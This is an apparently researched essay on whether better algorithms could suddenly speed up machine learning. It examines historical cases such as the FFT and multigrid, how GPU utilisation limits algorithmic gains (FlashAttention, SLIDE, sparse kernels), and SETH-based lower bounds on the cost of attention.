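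Sherry and Thompson estimate how often such changes happened. Between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm family whose best algorithm took n³ steps had a 1.55% chance per year of moving to n², and one at n² had a 0.5% chance of moving to n. Over ten years, the chances are about 14% and 5% (our calculation). These averages may be too high for the present, because progress has slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families then known. Sherry and Thompson suggest that it slowed because some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, the easier discoveries had run out, or researchers had turned to approximate methods.

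The last possibility matters for machine learning. The study covers only problems with an exact answer and algorithms guaranteed to find it. This excludes a program that detects edges in an image, or one that finds a good delivery route without proving it is the shortest. Some approximate methods have better growth rates than any known exact one. For the search-tree problem above, researchers later found approximate algorithms that take a number of steps proportional to n. Neural networks are approximate almost by definition, and training one is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights. Sherry and Thompson suggest that better algorithms have been particularly important in machine learning because its datasets are so large, but they are extrapolating from problems of a different kind.

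Later work covers some of what the study left out. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) gathers the memory requirements of more than 800 algorithms from the same sample, including many that the original papers never gave. It also cites surveys of lower bounds for the same families, which help show where improvement is still possible. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) examines approximate methods. Both extensions are relevant to neural networks, which tolerate small errors and often take longer to move numbers between memory and processor than to calculate with them.

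### The fast Fourier transform

The commenter listed the fast Fourier transform among the possible precedents. The direct method of splitting a signal into its frequencies compares all n samples with each of n frequencies, which takes about n² steps. The fast method separates the samples into those at odd and even positions, transforms each half in the same way, and combines the results. The halving continues until only single samples remain, which takes about log₂ n rounds of n steps each, or n log₂ n steps in total.

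For 1,024 samples, the direct method takes 1,048,576 steps and the fast Fourier transform takes 10,240, a calculated speed-up of about 102 times. The speed-up is only about 11 times for 64 samples, but more than 50,000 times for a million. The fast Fourier transform therefore passes the commenter's test if people were already transforming signals of about 1,000 samples before James Cooley and John Tukey published the method in 1965.

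Researchers could certainly have transformed 1,024 samples with the direct method. A large scientific computer of the early 1960s performed very roughly 100,000 arithmetic operations a second, so the calculation would have taken about ten seconds. Somebody working by hand could manage only a few dozen samples and would have gained much less from the fast method. It is harder to establish whether 1,024 samples was typical, because many researchers presumably avoided long transforms or chose other methods when computer time was expensive. The gain was clearest for people who needed many transforms at once. At the same computer speed, transforming every row and column of a square image with 1,024 points on each side would take about six hours with the direct method and three and a half minutes with the fast one (arithmetic).

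The fast Fourier transform is probably the strongest of the commenter's examples, since the gain in speed was sudden and people could use it on the computers they already had. The economic effect was much slower, because most of the technologies that rely on the transform, such as digital audio and wireless communication, also needed cheap chips and ways to digitise signals, which took decades to spread. The date of the discovery is also unclear, since Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out essentially the same method in the early nineteenth century. It had little effect then because nobody had a machine that could run it on long signals.

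### Linear programming

Linear programming is the problem of finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply 50 shops from five warehouses, when costs and limits vary in proportion to the quantities. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 treats the possible plans as a shape with many corners and moves from each corner to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. The commenter named it as another possible precedent.

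Dantzig's simplex method had few practical rivals, so there is no good way to tell whether it made existing jobs 100 times faster. It better fits the commenter's weaker test, an advance that made a field viable. Like quicksort, it is usually fast in practice despite a bad worst case, which for simplex is exponential time. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid algorithm never takes more than polynomial time. This was a change of complexity class by the textbook definition, but the ellipsoid algorithm was slower than the simplex method in practice. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method had both a polynomial guarantee and good practical speed.

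Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of their study, quote the mathematician Martin Grötschel on a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of roughly 43,000.

The second factor is far above 100, but it built up over 15 years. At an even pace, that works out to algorithms becoming about twice as fast each year, and a 100-fold gain taking six or seven years. Grötschel's figures don't show whether the pace was even. Because they cover a single model, they also can't show whether the improvement was in how running time grows with problem size or in the constant factor. A 2010 report to the US president treated linear programming as typical when it claimed that gains from algorithms had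 far exceeded those from hardware in many areas. Sherry and Thompson warn against generalizing in this way.

### Multigrid solvers

Engineers often calculate how a quantity such as temperature varies across an object. They cover the object with a grid and write an equation for each point, relating its temperature to those of its neighbours. A simple solver starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts every point to fit the points around it. This quickly removes local errors, but an error spread across the whole grid takes much longer to remove because each adjustment passes information only to the next point. A multigrid solver also works on coarser copies of the grid, where a wide error covers only a few points and is easy to correct.

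Methods for a flat, square grid with n points show how much the speed-up depends on which ones are compared. The step counts below are for a standard heat problem on a 100 by 100 grid and ignore constant factors (arithmetic).

| Method | Growth rate | Steps for 10,000 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elimination adapted to the grid | n² | 100 million |
| Improved repeated adjustment (over-relaxation) | n^1.5 | 1 million |
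| A solver based on the fast Fourier transform | n log₂ n | 130,000 |
| Multigrid | n | 10,000 |

Multigrid is 10,000 times faster than elimination, 100 times faster than over-relaxation and only 13 times faster than the Fourier method. The Fourier method works only on fairly regular problems, so multigrid was a larger advance for irregular ones. But Christiano's claim about somewhat worse versions fits this case well. Over-relaxation was available by 1950, more than a decade before the first multigrid methods, and it was 100 times faster than elimination, which is half of multigrid's improvement on a logarithmic scale. Multigrid became important in engineering and physics simulation, although there was no obvious moment when it changed the economy.

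The commenter also suggested two inventions whose economic effects were easier to see. The first, which they called a "probable" example, was public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. It made something new possible rather than speeding up an existing computation, so it also fits the weaker test better. The second was MP3 audio compression, which made many applications practical at about the time ordinary computers became fast enough to play the files. The commenter thought the effect of MP3 might have been sudden but attributed it more to engineering than to a better growth rate.

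### Which problems still have room for a jump

Researchers can use up the large improvements quickly, as they did with the maximum subarray problem. Given a list of n numbers, some of them negative, the task is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers with the highest total. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a solution that took n³ steps. Over the next two years he reduced this to n², and Michael Shamos reduced it to n log n. In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that takes about n steps.

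For 1,000 numbers, the three improvements sped up the algorithm by factors of about 1,000, 100 and 10 (arithmetic). The first two meet the commenter's speed condition if lists of that length were typical. No comparable jump can follow, because an algorithm has to read every number at least once, so its running time can't grow more slowly than n. A forecast of enormous progress would therefore have been reasonable in 1977 but wrong in 1983.

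The commenter expected jumps mainly in obscure problems because of this selection effect. When a problem attracts a lot of attention, researchers make its large improvements early, and later observers see a mature field with slow progress. The textbook study averages over both periods, so its rates probably overstate the chance of a jump in a problem that many people have worked on for decades. They may understate it for a problem that has only recently become important.

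Neglect can also sustain itself. The commenter pointed out that people care little about some problems because no fast solution exists, so nobody can use them as components of anything larger. A researcher designing a learning system has little reason to include a step that takes a week when another takes a second. Few people then use the slow step, so few try to speed it up.

Machine learning seems to contain both kinds of problem. Matrix multiplication is among the most heavily studied operations in computing, and a better method would be valuable far beyond AI. Attention became a major use of computation only after the transformer appeared in 2017, but many researchers have since had strong commercial reasons to reduce the computation it needs. Christiano's argument is fairly strong for these steps, and a simple 100-fold improvement would be surprising.

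The argument is weaker for learning itself. Companies put most of their effort into improving networks that already work, using operations that run fast on existing chips. They have much less reason to search for a completely different way of learning, especially one that would perform worse at first. A neglected problem of the kind the commenter describes could remain there, perhaps as one slow step in a method that nobody currently uses. The historical record also helps least there, because Sherry and Thompson could only measure progress on problems that somebody had already defined.

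## The view that GPUs cancel most of the gain, and the measurements behind it

Sherry and Thompson compared algorithms by counting steps, which predicts running time well only if the steps take about equally long. On a current GPU, some kinds of arithmetic run about 30 times faster than others, and a step that fetches numbers from scattered places in memory can take thousands of times longer than the fastest arithmetic. This is why the 2018 commenter, who expected better growth rates in computer vision, also expected the gain to be disappointing.

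*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the algorithmic parts by 1989, but ordinary processors multiplied matrices too slowly to train networks with many layers. Training them became practical when researchers began to use GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics and video games. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team managed the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

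Chip designers have since optimised for the networks that became dominant. Hooker describes the trouble researchers had with capsule networks, vision models meant to cope better with rotated objects. These run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. If she is right, a better learning algorithm could already be in the literature, recorded as a failure because researchers tested it on a chip that ran it badly. It would also be of little use until somebody built a suitable chip.

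Erik Bernhardsson, who wrote the search library Annoy, had predicted the opposite four years earlier. In *My issue with GPU-accelerated deep learning* (2016), he objected that the work for each batch of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. Word2vec, a program that learns which words are related, avoids some of this work by arranging its vocabulary as a tree. With a million words, it makes about 20 yes-or-no decisions instead of calculating a million scores. Bernhardsson suspected that nobody could do this on a GPU. He still guessed that beyond about a billion weights, networks using such structures would beat brute force on GPUs, both for language and for recommending products, though he had seen no research on the question.

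His guess has so far been wrong for language models. Leading models passed a billion weights in about 2019 and still do nearly all their arithmetic as dense matrix multiplication. Many now use only part of their weights for each token, which is closer to what he guessed, but they select large blocks of weights and multiply those densely.

### What a GPU does fast

A modern GPU has general arithmetic units and matrix units, which multiply small tables of numbers in a single operation. NVIDIA's data sheet for its current Rubin GPU lists 4,000 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit matrix multiplication and 130 trillion for general 32-bit arithmetic, a ratio of about 31. *FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the older H100 that work out to a ratio of about 15. An algorithm that can't use the matrix units is therefore at a larger disadvantage than it was a few years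 ago.

Memory bandwidth also limits speed. The Rubin GPU can read 19.2 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so it can do about 208 matrix operations in the time it takes to read one byte (arithmetic). An algorithm that does fewer operations per byte read leaves the matrix units idle part of the time.

Large matrix multiplications avoid this problem because they use each number many times after fetching it. A language model writing for one user fetches each weight, which takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, which limits the chip to less than 0.5% of its peak speed. If the same server writes for 208 users at once, it can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them, which in principle is enough to keep the matrix units busy.

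Tree searches and lookup tables also use GPUs inefficiently because they read small pieces of data from unpredictable places. A GPU fetches at least 32 bytes at a time, so a program that needs a single two-byte number wastes about 94% of what it fetches. The GPU also runs its threads in groups of 32 that follow the same instructions. If half of a group takes the left branch of a tree and half takes the right, the group must run both branches in turn.

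### Operations saved and utilisation lost

An algorithm's running time is its number of operations divided by the speed it reaches, and that speed is the chip's peak multiplied by the algorithm's utilisation. For two algorithms on the same chip, this gives a simple rule:

net speed-up = (old operations ÷ new operations) × (new utilisation ÷ old utilisation)

An algorithm that needs 100 times fewer operations but reaches only one-fiftieth of the utilisation is therefore twice as fast.

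The Rubin figures show how large the loss can be. The table assumes that the old algorithm runs at the full speed of the matrix units, that the two algorithms have equal constant factors, and that, in the last two rows, the new one does two operations on each two-byte number it fetches (arithmetic).

| How the new algorithm uses the chip | Top speed, trillion FLOP per second | Saving in operations needed to break even | Size above which n log₂ n beats n² |
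| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix units, reusing data | 4,000 | 1 | any |
| General units, reusing data | 130 | 31 | 250 |
| Reads each number once, in order | 19 | 210 | 2,300 |
| Reads each number once, from scattered places | 1.2 | 3,300 | 52,000 |

The loss is roughly a constant factor, so an algorithm with a better growth rate still becomes faster on a GPU, but only at a larger input size. With scattered reads, an n log₂ n algorithm would be slower than an n² one on 10,000 items but about 15 times faster on a million. Counting only operations would give a speedup of 50,000 times on a million items.

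Utilisation can also change greatly while the growth rate stays the same. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* gives the example of multiplying two tables, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. A simple Python program takes more than two minutes, while a standard library takes about 40 milliseconds. The library is over 3,000 times faster, mostly because its code is efficient and makes better use of the fast memory near the processor.

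### FlashAttention

FlashAttention is the clearest case in machine learning of data movement mattering more than arithmetic. Standard attention multiplies queries by keys and writes the resulting scores to the GPU's main memory. It then reads them back and applies softmax, which turns each row into positive shares that add up to one. It writes out the shares and reads them again to compute weighted sums of the values. The scores and the shares each fill a table of n² entries for a context of n tokens, and moving these tables to and from memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

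*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gets the same result without writing out the whole table. The program copies a block of keys and values into the small, fast memory on the chip, calculates the scores for that block and adds its contribution to the output. Softmax complicates this because each share depends on every score in the row. The program therefore keeps the largest score so far and a running total, and rescales its earlier results whenever a later block contains a larger score. During training it recalculates the scores for the backward pass, which is faster than storing them and reading them back.

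Dao and colleagues measured both versions on an A100 GPU, using the dimensions of the language model GPT-2 medium and a context of 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention did more arithmetic (75.2 billion FLOP instead of 66.6 billion) but moved less data (4.4 gigabytes instead of 40.3). It ran in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. In terms of the rule above, it did 13% more operations at about 6.4 times the utilisation, which made it 5.7 times as fast.

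FlashAttention's gain is in the constant factor. Arithmetic and data movement both still grow as n², and Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on the growth of FlashAttention's data movement for every size of on-chip memory. FlashAttention still cut the training time of GPT-2 medium to 6.9 days, from 11.5 days with the well-optimised Megatron-LM software.

FlashAttention also made it harder for methods with better growth rates to compete. By 2022 researchers had published many approximate forms of attention whose computation grew only in proportion to n, or nearly so. Many were no faster than standard attention in practice, which Dao and colleagues attribute largely to neglect of memory access. Approximate methods began to run faster than FlashAttention only at lengths somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens. On a set of tests with 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, one of them, Linformer,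 was 2.5 times as fast as standard attention, and FlashAttention was 2.4 times as fast. Linformer's average accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 59.8% for FlashAttention.

Dao and colleagues then combined the two ideas by skipping whole blocks of the table. This version was 2.8 times as fast as standard attention on the same tests, with 59.6% accuracy, and its running time fell in proportion to the number of blocks skipped. Skipping the same number of individual entries scattered over the table would have saved as much arithmetic but probably little time.

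On newer chips, the matrix units have improved so much faster than the rest of the chip that other steps in attention now limit its speed. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) therefore redesigned the method for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in *FlashAttention-4*. According to their post on the work, matrix speed rose from 1,000 to 2,250 trillion FLOP per second between the H100 and the Blackwell B200, while the number of units that calculate exponentials, which softmax needs, stayed the same. Further work on this already fast program brings smaller gains. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, improved its average speed by 7.3% across 24 test cases, although one of the four kinds of calculation they tested became 1.5% slower.

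### FlashFFTConv

An algorithm with a better growth rate can still be slow if it doesn't suit the chip, as the fast Fourier transform shows. Some language models replace attention with a long convolution, in which each position's output is a sum of all earlier inputs, with weights that depend on distance. Calculating this directly takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform reduces that to about n log n, but Fu and colleagues found that these models still ran more slowly than the best transformers. The transform made poor use of the matrix units, and for long inputs it repeatedly moved intermediate results to and from main memory.

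They solved this by doing more arithmetic. Instead of repeatedly halving the input, they split its length into two, three or four factors and compute the transform with one round of matrix multiplication per factor. For 4,096 positions, the ordinary method takes 12 rounds of 4,096 steps, or about 49,000. Splitting 4,096 into 16 × 16 × 16 gives three rounds in which each position takes 16 steps, or about 197,000 in total. This is four times as much work, but the matrices are now the right size for the GPU's matrix units, which on an H100 are 15 times faster than its general-purpose units. By this arithmetic, which ignores constant factors, the new method would be almost four times as fast if both methods reached their peak speeds.

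FlashFFTConv was up to 7.93 times as fast as the version in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and made whole models up to 4.4 times as fast. It worked for inputs of 256 to 4 million positions. Models using it reached up to 62.3% of the chip's peak speed and ran faster than transformers using FlashAttention-2 on inputs of 2,000 tokens or more. Fu and colleagues also found that a small language model with a fixed training budget scored better at predicting text when trained with FlashFFTConv.

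With two factors the arithmetic grows as n^1.5, and with three as n^1.33. Both are somewhat worse than n log n, though Fu and colleagues add factors as the input gets longer. The n log n algorithm was always worth having, but people saw little of its benefit until Fu and colleagues rewrote it for the chip, using software alone.

### SLIDE

*SLIDE* (Chen, Medini and colleagues, 2019) tested something close to Bernhardsson's bet by training networks to choose among a huge number of labels. On the larger of its two datasets, which is used for recommending Amazon products, the network had 128 units in its middle layer and 670,091 output neurons, one for each label. More than 99% of the computation was in the last layer, where nearly all the neurons were irrelevant to any one example.

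SLIDE finds the relevant neurons by locality-sensitive hashing, a technique that gives similar lists of numbers the same short code with high probability. The program calculates a code for each output neuron from its weights and files the neuron in a table under that code. For each example, it calculates a code in the same way, looks up the neurons filed under matching codes and treats the outputs of all the others as zero. The backward pass updates only the selected neurons. The program has to refile the neurons as their weights change, but it does this less often as training proceeds.

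On the Amazon data, SLIDE used about 3,000 output neurons per example, roughly 1/220 of the full layer. It trained the network in 2 hours on 44 CPU cores, while TensorFlow took 5.5 hours to train the same network on an NVIDIA V100 GPU. Further tuning raised SLIDE's speed advantage from 2.7 times to 3.5 times. On the smaller dataset, with 205,443 labels, SLIDE was 1.8 times as fast as the GPU. It lost no accuracy. Choosing output neurons at random worked much worse, and a decent result required about 20% of them.

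Before tuning, SLIDE was about 8 times as fast as TensorFlow on the same CPU. A 220-fold saving in the layer that accounted for almost all the computation therefore produced only about an 8-fold speedup, even though a CPU handles irregular reads much better than a GPU does. Chen and colleagues found that the program spent much of its time waiting for memory. It also had to calculate the codes and maintain the tables.

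But the GPU baseline looks weak. The last layer has about 86 million weights, so at 6 FLOP per weight, one pass through the 490,449 training examples takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A V100 can do roughly 15 trillion FLOP per second without its matrix units, enough for over 1,000 passes in 5.5 hours. The network presumably needed far fewer, so the GPU must have spent most of that time on something other than this arithmetic. A better GPU program might well have beaten SLIDE. Chen and colleagues also mention that GPUs don't always show an advantage on inputs this sparse, with only about 75 nonzero entries each in the smaller dataset.

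TWIML AI's *SLIDE*, an article based on an interview with Chen, reports that the team had tried the method only on this kind of classification with fully connected layers, and that the hash tables' memory needs made a GPU version difficult. SLIDE is good evidence that a search structure can save enough work for a chip to compete with a much more powerful one, but weaker evidence that Bernhardsson's idea would work for a transformer, whose computation is spread over dozens of layers, each much narrower than 670,091 units.

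### When skipping zeros pays

Hooker's essay gave pruning as another example of the mismatch. Pruning sets a network's least useful weights to zero, often with little loss of accuracy. If half the weights are zero, half the multiplications are unnecessary, but in 2020 a GPU usually ran no faster when the zeros were scattered irregularly. She predicted that new chips or new kernels (programs that carry out one operation on a GPU) would fix the problem within a few generations.

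Her prediction has partly come true. *MACKO* (2025) describes a kernel that multiplies a pruned table of weights by a single list of inputs. It matches the speed of NVIDIA's dense library when 20% to 30% of the weights are zero and is faster above that. The method in *Celty* (2026) also skips zeros in the inputs. On smaller layers it is about 1.2 times slower than the dense library when 30% are zero, but it is faster on most layers at 50% and above. The paper also proposes chip changes that would increase the speed-up. The table compares these speed-ups with the calculated number of multiplications saved, assuming for Celty's method that the weights and inputs each have the stated share of zeros and that the zeros fall independently.

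| Zeros skipped | Share of zeros | Multiplications saved | Speed-up over dense | Relative utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the weights | 50% | 2 times | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| In the weights | 70% | 3.3 times | 1.96 | 0.59 |
| In the weights | 95% | 20 times | 5.62 | 0.28 |
| In weights and inputs | 50% | 4 times | 1.49 | 0.37 |
| In weights and inputs | 70% | 11 times | 2.19 | 0.20 |
| In weights and inputs, with proposed chip changes | 50% | 4 times | 2.73 | 0.68 |
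| In weights and inputs, with proposed chip changes | 70% | 11 times | 4.06 | 0.37 |

The sparse kernels keep a fair part of the saving, but this comparison is unusually unfavorable to the dense method. With a single list of inputs, the dense method spends nearly all its time fetching weights and leaves the matrix units almost idle. A sparse kernel has fewer weights to fetch and loses little speed by not using those units. When a model is being trained or is serving many users together, it processes hundreds or thousands of tokens at once. The dense method can then run near the chip's peak speed, and a sparse kernel would need many more of the weights to be zero to beat it.

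Results for somewhat larger batches are appearing. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) tests an H100 kernel on batches of 16 and 32 lists of inputs, with 50% to 70% of the weights at zero. It claims that the kernel is the first to beat dense multiplication on modern GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the kind of GPU that data centres use. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents kernels for training and running a model's feed-forward layers. These kernels store the nonzero results in a format that the next multiplication can use without extra conversion.

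*A Novel Compiler Transformation for Fast Sparse Matrix Multiplication in GPUs* (2025) tested 3,608 pruned tables, each at least 50% zeros, on an A100. Its method beat the dense library on 86% to 90% of them and was 1.40 to 1.54 times as fast on average, but the library's matrix units were switched off. Those units have about 16 times the peak speed of the A100's general ones, so the result doesn't show that sparse multiplication beats the dense method people actually use.

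None of these kernels changes a growth rate by itself. If half the weights are zero in both a small model and a large one, the saving is a factor of two in each. The growth rate would improve only if larger models could use a smaller and smaller share of their weights.

### Images left compressed

The 2018 commenter predicted that vision algorithms would work on compressed images and read only the coefficients they needed. Gueguen and colleagues (2018) published a partial test in *Faster Neural Networks Straight from JPEG*, training networks on the coefficients in JPEG files instead of on pixels. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, one for each of 64 patterns of light and dark. It then rounds the coefficients, which turns many into zeros. A standard network, ResNet-50, ran 1.77 times as fast when adapted to read these coefficients,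 with about the same accuracy.

Park and Johnson (2023), in *RGB no more*, did something similar with vision transformers. Training became up to 39.2% faster and running the model up to 17.9% faster, with no loss of accuracy.

These gains are useful but small, as the commenter had feared, and they are constant factors. A picture with twice the width and height has four times as many blocks, and the networks process all of them. They also process the full tables of coefficients, including the zeros. Changing the growth rate would require a network that selects which coefficients to read, and these networks don't implement that part of the idea.

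Suppose a network needed only 50,000 of the 12 million coefficients for one colour channel of a 12-megapixel photograph, a 240-fold reduction. On the Rubin GPU, the program's speed would stay about the same if those coefficients lay next to each other in memory, but it would run about 14 times slower if they were scattered and the network used each one only once (arithmetic). Most image classifiers already use a cruder solution, shrinking every picture to a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so their computation doesn't rise with the camera's resolution. Reading selected coefficients would help mainly with tasks that need fine detail in a few places.

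### When the gain is large enough to justify new hardware

One reply to the hardware argument is that companies would change the hardware for a good enough algorithm. Hooker put the price of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million in 2020. A company that halved its spending on a $1 billion-a-year computation would save $500 million a year, enough to recover $80 million in about two months. Even if a leading chip now costs several times more to develop, that cost is a small obstacle for a proven improvement.

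Proving that the algorithm works at a useful scale is harder, because somebody first has to do it on chips that run the algorithm badly. Hooker also notes that a chip is worth building only if its use will last more than three years, which favours operations that companies already rely on, such as matrix multiplication. Developing the chip takes another two or three years. The commenter's takeoff scenario requires a sudden gain on existing computers. If an algorithm needed new chips, competitors would probably have time to learn about it and the improvement would arrive more gradually.

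A new kernel can spread much faster, since anyone with the right GPU can download it, but writing one still takes skill. Dao and colleagues had to use a low-level programming language, and they warned that each new form of attention would need its own kernel, which might not carry over to the next generation of chips.

*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* gives another reason to doubt that hardware would cancel the whole gain. It claims that improvements in growth rate are usually either useless in practice or save a factor of 1,000 or more. In one example, a translation program checked every pair of French and English words against every sentence, which took about 90 trillion checks. Checking only the pairs that occur in each sentence reduced this to about 10 million. If an algorithm with a 1,000-fold saving reached one-fiftieth of the old utilisation, it would still be 20 times as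 fast. But the examples come from ordinary software that nobody had optimised carefully, whereas neural networks already rely on some of the most heavily tuned programs in computing. A factor of 1,000 would also be too small to make up for the slowdown from scattered reads on a Rubin GPU.

GPUs also run algorithms other than dense matrix multiplication, such as Fourier transforms and sparse multiplication, and NVIDIA supplies libraries for both. The methods that gained most on GPUs, FlashFFTConv and the block-skipping version of FlashAttention, kept their remaining work in dense blocks. Engineers could probably use dense blocks in the same way for many improvements to today's networks.

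It is much harder to predict how well a completely new learning algorithm would run on a GPU, because nobody knows which operations it would use. Byrnes imagined one that infers small probabilistic programs. If it constantly followed different branches for different examples, it would suit a GPU very badly and might run better on ordinary processors.

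## Whether attention could be computed in fewer steps

Attention is the obvious place to look for a better algorithm because its computation grows with the square of the context length n, but the work in the weight matrices limits the possible savings. If attention took no computation at all, a layer would run faster by a factor of 1 + n/(6d), where d is the model's width. For a width of 8,192, that factor is about 1.08 at 4,096 tokens and 21 at a million (arithmetic). If software already skips the comparisons with later tokens, attention takes half as much computation, and the factor at a million tokens falls to about 11. The possible speedup is larger in models that use only some of their weights for each token, because the rest of the layer does less work.

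According to a summary of *Every Attention Matters*, a report on the Ring-linear models, much of pretraining uses 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the short end of this range, and methods with slower growth tend to help only beyond about 8,000. At that length, eliminating all of attention's computation would save at most 14% of the total in the example above (arithmetic). Slower growth would therefore help much more when people give a model whole books or code bases than it would in pretraining.

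### The hypothesis behind the lower bounds

Unlike text prediction as a whole, attention has a known lower bound. It depends on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), an unproven assumption about a logic puzzle called satisfiability. Given a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true", the task is to decide whether some setting of the N yes-or-no variables makes every clause true. A program can always try all 2^N settings. According to SETH, reducing the exponent by any fixed fraction, even from N to 0.99N, is impossible once the clauses are long enough.

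SETH is stronger than the conjecture that P and NP are different, so a proof is probably a long way off. SETH could also be false. But researchers have looked for faster satisfiability algorithms for decades, and the lower bounds show that a much faster attention algorithm that worked on every input would provide one.

### From a logic puzzle to attention

The argument is a reduction, which uses a solver for one problem to solve another. Suppose a formula has 40 variables. The reduction splits them into two groups of 20, each with 2²⁰ (about a million) possible settings. For each setting of a group, it makes a list with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting makes the clause true on its own and 1 if it doesn't. A setting from the first group and one from the second together make the formula true exactly when no clause has a 1 in both lists.

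Deciding whether such a pair exists is the orthogonal vectors problem. With n lists in each group, checking every pair takes about n² comparisons. Here that is roughly a trillion, which is no better than trying every setting of the 40 variables. A method that took n^1.9 comparisons would need only 2³⁸, or 2^(0.95 × 40), and SETH rules out a general saving of this kind.

Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, showed how to use an attention calculation to solve a version of the problem that asks whether any pair of lists has at least t ones in common. In simplified form, the first group's lists become the queries, and the second group's lists, multiplied by 2 ln n, become the keys. Every value is 1, and the calculation leaves out softmax's final division. Attention takes the exponential of each score, so two lists with s ones in common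 add n^(2s) to the output.

If no pair has t ones in common, each output is a sum of n terms of at most n^(2t−2), so it is at most n^(2t−1). If some pair does, at least one output is n^(2t) or more. For n = 1,000 and t = 3, every output is at most 10¹⁵ in the first case, and at least one is 10¹⁸ or more in the second. A program can tell which case holds by scanning the outputs in about n steps. An attention algorithm that took n^1.9 steps would therefore solve the orthogonal vectors problem almost as fast, and SETH would be false.

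Allowing approximate answers doesn't make the problem easier, because a thousandfold difference is still detectable when the error is 50%. Duman Keles and colleagues proved the same bound for softmax with its division, for both exact results and results within a fixed percentage. They also considered attention that compares each token only with its neighbours in a window of w tokens. This takes about n × w steps, and under SETH no algorithm can do substantially better on every input.

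### Why looking up one fact is the hard case

*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that whether attention can be approximated quickly depends on how large the numbers in the queries, keys and values are. If they stay well below the square root of log n, an algorithm can approximate attention in only slightly more than n steps. Once they are about that large, no algorithm can do it in n^1.9 steps, or in n to any other power below 2, if SETH holds. Both results allow a very small absolute error.

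The size of the numbers matters because softmax gives each token a share in proportion to the exponential of its score. For one token to get half of the total when a million others have equal scores, its score has to be higher than theirs by the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8. If all the numbers are small, no score can stand out by that much, so the output is a blurred average over many tokens, which is easy to approximate. With large numbers, a single token can dominate, and a fast method has to find it. The hard case is therefore close to what people want from a long context, such as finding one sentence in a thousand pages.

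Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues report in *Support Basis* that the numbers in real models are rarely small enough for Alman and Song's fast algorithm. They propose another method that doesn't need the numbers to be that small. Unless SETH is false, it can't be both fast and accurate on every possible input, but it could still work well on the inputs that occur in practice.

### A task that no faster model can do

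A developer could avoid these bounds by replacing attention. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, therefore proved a bound for a task instead of for attention itself. A subquadratic method is one whose number of steps grows as a power of n below 2. In the task, a model gets n short documents and must find the two that are most alike, or the two that are least alike. A list of ones and zeros records which of a set of key words each document contains. Cosine similarity then measures how alike two documents are by how closely their lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

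Under SETH, any algorithm, including any neural network, needs about n² steps for this once n is large enough. Allowing approximate answers doesn't help much, since the bound for the least similar pair holds even when the answer may be off by any constant factor. Alman and Yu also showed that one attention unit, with small ordinary networks before and after it, can decide whether any pair is more similar than a given threshold. Under SETH, the transformer's n² steps are therefore close to the best possible for this task, and every subquadratic model must fail on some large inputs.

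It is less clear whether the failure would matter. A million-token context could hold 10,000 paragraphs of 100 tokens, or about 50 million pairs. An ordinary program could compare their key words in seconds, so a language model that can run code doesn't need attention for this. Alman and Yu mention plagiarism detection and team matching as tasks that involve the same problem. Most questions about a long document seem to need far fewer comparisons, though nobody has measured how often ordinary language work implicitly requires a search over all pairs.

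### What the proofs leave open

The bounds apply to the hardest inputs of each size, and ordinary text may be much easier. Duman Keles and colleagues say it is still an open question whether similar bounds hold for average inputs, or for randomised algorithms that are right with high probability.

If SETH is true, the proofs rule out a lower power of n, such as n^1.9, but not n² divided by log₂ n, which would be 20 times fewer steps at a million tokens. They also allow a method that is 100 times faster at every length, so the commenter's factor of 100 could in principle come from a smaller constant.

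Most importantly, a model that predicts text equally well with a different operation is just as useful, even if that operation's outputs are nothing like those of attention. Developers have tried two main approaches: replacing the growing record of past tokens with a fixed-size summary, and keeping the record but reading only part of it.

### Linear attention

To write each new token, a standard transformer needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which the server keeps in memory as the KV cache. Linear attention leaves out the exponential, so the output is (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + …, where q is the query, k a key and v a value. Because q appears in every term, the program can sum the products of keys and values first, then multiply the sum by q.

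That sum is a fixed-size table called the state. For each new token, the program adds one product to the state and multiplies the state by the query. Attention normally runs in several parallel units called heads, which are often 128 numbers wide. At that width, linear attention takes about 65,000 FLOP per token in each head, however long the context is. Standard attention takes the same amount when the context is 128 tokens long, and about 7,800 times as much when it is a million (arithmetic).

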